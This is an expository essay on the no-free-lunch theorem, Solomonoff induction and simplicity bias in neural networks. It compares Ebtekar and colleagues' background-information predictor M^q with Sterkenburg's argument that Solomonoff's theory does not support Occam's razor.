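In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that real data sets and neural networks share a bias towards low complexity. They found that architectures designed for one domain, such as images, could compress data from seemingly unrelated domains. Language models were more likely to generate low-complexity sequences than complex ones, even with random weights, which agrees with the simplicity bias that others measured in small untrained networks. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single class of models can predict well across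 many domains and sample sizes.

This evidence explains past success better than it justifies future predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what the complexity is measured relative to, and why the same preference for short programs should work on new data. If we answer that it has worked so far, we are learning a prior from past tasks, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to that learning too.

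To see why, suppose the 19^19 functions in the example (about 2 × 10^24) are numbered. A series of tasks is then itself a function, which maps each task's position in the series to the number of its correct function. Even if the correct function was x in each of the first thousand tasks, all 19^19 functions remain possible for the next task, and each begins equally many continuations of the series.

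The theorem also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each compute one of the functions and survive a day only if they give the right output for that day's input. After three days, only creatures that are right at 4, 8 and 11 remain. If the original population contained every function in equal numbers, only one in 19 of these survivors gives the right output for a new input on the fourth day. A larger share is right only if the original population was already weighted towards suitable functions.

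Goldblum and colleagues could reply that they set out to explain why current methods work, and that an explanation can rely on facts about the world without proving that those facts will persist. This seems a fair defence. The theorem shows that data alone can't justify a bias, but a match between the bias and the data could still explain why a network predicted well.

### Giving the reference machine background information

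Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for an absolute measure of simplicity and favour accessible predictors, meaning those that someone with a given body of information could specify briefly. For example, someone who has a copy of *Hamlet* can specify the play by its title, while someone without a copy needs the whole text, perhaps compressed.

They formalise this with a universal machine U that has an extra read-only tape holding all the learner's background information q, which could be a snapshot of the World Wide Web. Let M^q(x) be the probability that a random program with access to q produces an output that begins with x. M^q is the Solomonoff prior for growing sequences, except that q does not count towards the length of the program.

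A rival predictor has some code p. Define the information that p adds about x as

I(p:x|q) = log₂ M^(p,q)(x) − log₂ M^q(x),

where M^(p,q) has access to both p and q. This is the number of bits that access to p would save in predicting x. Their Theorem 3 states that, on every sequence x,

loss of M^q ≤ loss of the rival + I(p:x|q) + c,

where c depends only on U. The proof has three steps:

1. A short program with access to p can run the rival predictor, so M^p gives x at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives it.
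2. A program can ignore q, so M^(p,q) gives x at least a fixed fraction of the probability under M^p.
3. The loss of M^(p,q) therefore exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. By definition, the loss of M^q exceeds the loss of M^(p,q) by I(p:x|q).

The ordinary mixture bound includes the full length of the rival's code, while the bound in Theorem 3 includes only the information that code contains about the data. Suppose the rival is a network whose code contains a billion random bits for its initial weights. Specifying it takes about a billion bits, so the mixture bound is useless. But if the random bits are unrelated to x, I(p:x|q) is small and M^q does almost as well as the network. By contrast, a rival whose code contains the results of a thousand future coin flips can beat M^q by a thousand bits.

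A further theorem limits the chance of finding such a predictor. If an r-bit program writes the code p using q and random bits, the probability that I(p:x|q) exceeds r plus a constant by k bits or more is at most 2^(−k). So if engineers are computable processes and q contains everything they know, they can't reliably design a predictor that does much better than M^q.

### What happens to the additive constant

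By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine can add the length of an interpreter to every program. If q already contains the interpreter, the program needs to include only the interpreter's address. An address among a million stored files takes about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where it ends, while the interpreter may take millions of bits. A store of every possible file doesn't help, because an address in it is about as long as the file.

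This also deals with the machine that has a million coin flips built in and prints them from a one-bit program. Only a learner who has seen the flips can build that machine, and a learner who already has them in q can specify them briefly. Choosing a reference machine thus means stating what the learner already knows.

The choice now lies in q, however, and it still affects predictions. We can build any finite q into another universal machine, so M^q is the ordinary Solomonoff prior for that machine. If q contains interpreters for both Python and a grue-like version of it, the lengths of their addresses help determine which gets more weight. Theorem 3 does not rule out a q that favours the grue-like version, so Neth's worry about short-run predictions remains.

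Treating past data as background information also has a drawback, because the learner need not predict that patterns in the data will continue. A Solomonoff learner that predicts a long run of zeros, one at a time, comes to assign almost all its probability to another zero. If the learner instead starts afresh with the same zeros available only in q, the probability it assigns to a 1 stays above a fixed positive number, however long the run.

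The predictor M^q is also incomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives each initial segment of n bits a fraction 2^(−n) of the time. It competes with any short, fast predictor, but the slowdown is exponential in that predictor's length, about a factor of 10^30 for a 100-bit predictor.

Finally, the guarantee allows M^q to predict badly as long as no accessible predictor does much better. It also covers only log loss, not the number of wrong guesses. For some sequences, guessing the symbol to which M^q assigns the higher probability is wrong every time, even though at least one of two simpler strategies, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, would be right at least half the time.

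### Sterkenburg's case against the simplicity reading

Sterkenburg accepts the mathematics of Solomonoff's theory but denies that it supports Occam's razor. When a computable distribution generates the data, the Solomonoff predictor converges to the right probabilities because its prior dominates that distribution, so every event with positive probability under the distribution also has positive probability under the prior. Any positive weight on the distribution is enough for convergence, so we could swap the weights of the thousand simplest hypotheses with those of a thousand much more complex ones without losing it.

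The definition in terms of short programs is also only one of several equivalent ways to define the prior. Sterkenburg cites a representation theorem according to which the same class of priors results if the random program bits come from any computable distribution that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. Such a distribution can make a longer program segment more probable than a shorter one. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, for example, a segment of twenty 1s has a probability of about 12%, while a segment consisting of a single 0 has a probability of 10%. Bayesian mixtures with computable weights also give the same class. If the prior's virtues don't depend on which definition we use, they can't depend on the program lengths used in one of them.

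Every prior corresponds to a code and favours whatever is simple in that code, even a prior that prefers the cubic to the straight line. This property therefore doesn't help justify any particular prior.

Sterkenburg's remaining objection is that no usable prediction method is universal. Putnam showed that every computable predictor is defeated by some computable sequence. Levin avoided this problem for priors by allowing any semi-measure that a program can approximate from below, a class that contains its own universal mixture. But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and approximations to a ratio can go up and down. They converge, but in general no program can tell when they are close to the limit.

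To make a prediction in time, we have to stop the approximation somewhere. If we use a computable rule to stop, we get a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies again. Giving the machine incomputable background information doesn't solve the problem, because we can repeat the argument with methods that use the same information.

On this view, advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor is little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Every finite approximation lacks the universal reliability that made the predictor attractive, and the theory doesn't determine which approximation is better in the short term. Sterkenburg applies this to Mingard and colleagues' finding that networks favour functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity. That finding identifies a particular bias, and the useful next step is to learn which data the bias suits.

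### Where the two sides disagree

Ebtekar and colleagues can grant much of this. They themselves write that "simplicity" can describe any preference, and their theorem also relies on dominance. But convergence in the limit is not enough for a learner with finite data. If a predictor has weight 2^(−1,000,000), its weight is positive, but the learner could lose a million bits relative to it before catching up. Some predictors must receive larger weights than others, and accessibility gives a reason for choosing which ones without assuming that the world is simple. Accessible predictors are the ones we could have used instead, so we would regret doing much worse than they do.

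Sterkenburg could reply that M^q is not accessible. The theorem shows that an inaccessible method keeps up with the accessible ones, but gives no such guarantee for any method we can run. A real learner still has to favour some regularities over others, and its success depends on whether the ones it favours occur in its data.

Ebtekar and colleagues use M^q as a benchmark. For example, some image classifiers recognise water birds by the water in the background. If M^q would make the same mistake from the same data, better algorithms cannot help and the learner needs more information. If M^q would avoid the mistake, a better algorithm may be possible. But nobody can compute what M^q would do, so in practice the best way to show that a better algorithm exists is to build one.

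Mixtures limited to programs of fixed length, time and memory, like the one Goodfire analysed, are a compromise, since they are computable in principle and still obey the usual loss bound. Putnam's construction still produces a sequence on which such a mixture loses at least one bit per symbol. But a program within the limits can generate no more symbols of that sequence than it has bits, because otherwise the mixture's loss would exceed the bound. The lack of universality therefore does limited harm if programs within the limits can exploit the regularities in the data, but that is an assumption about the data that no theorem guarantees.
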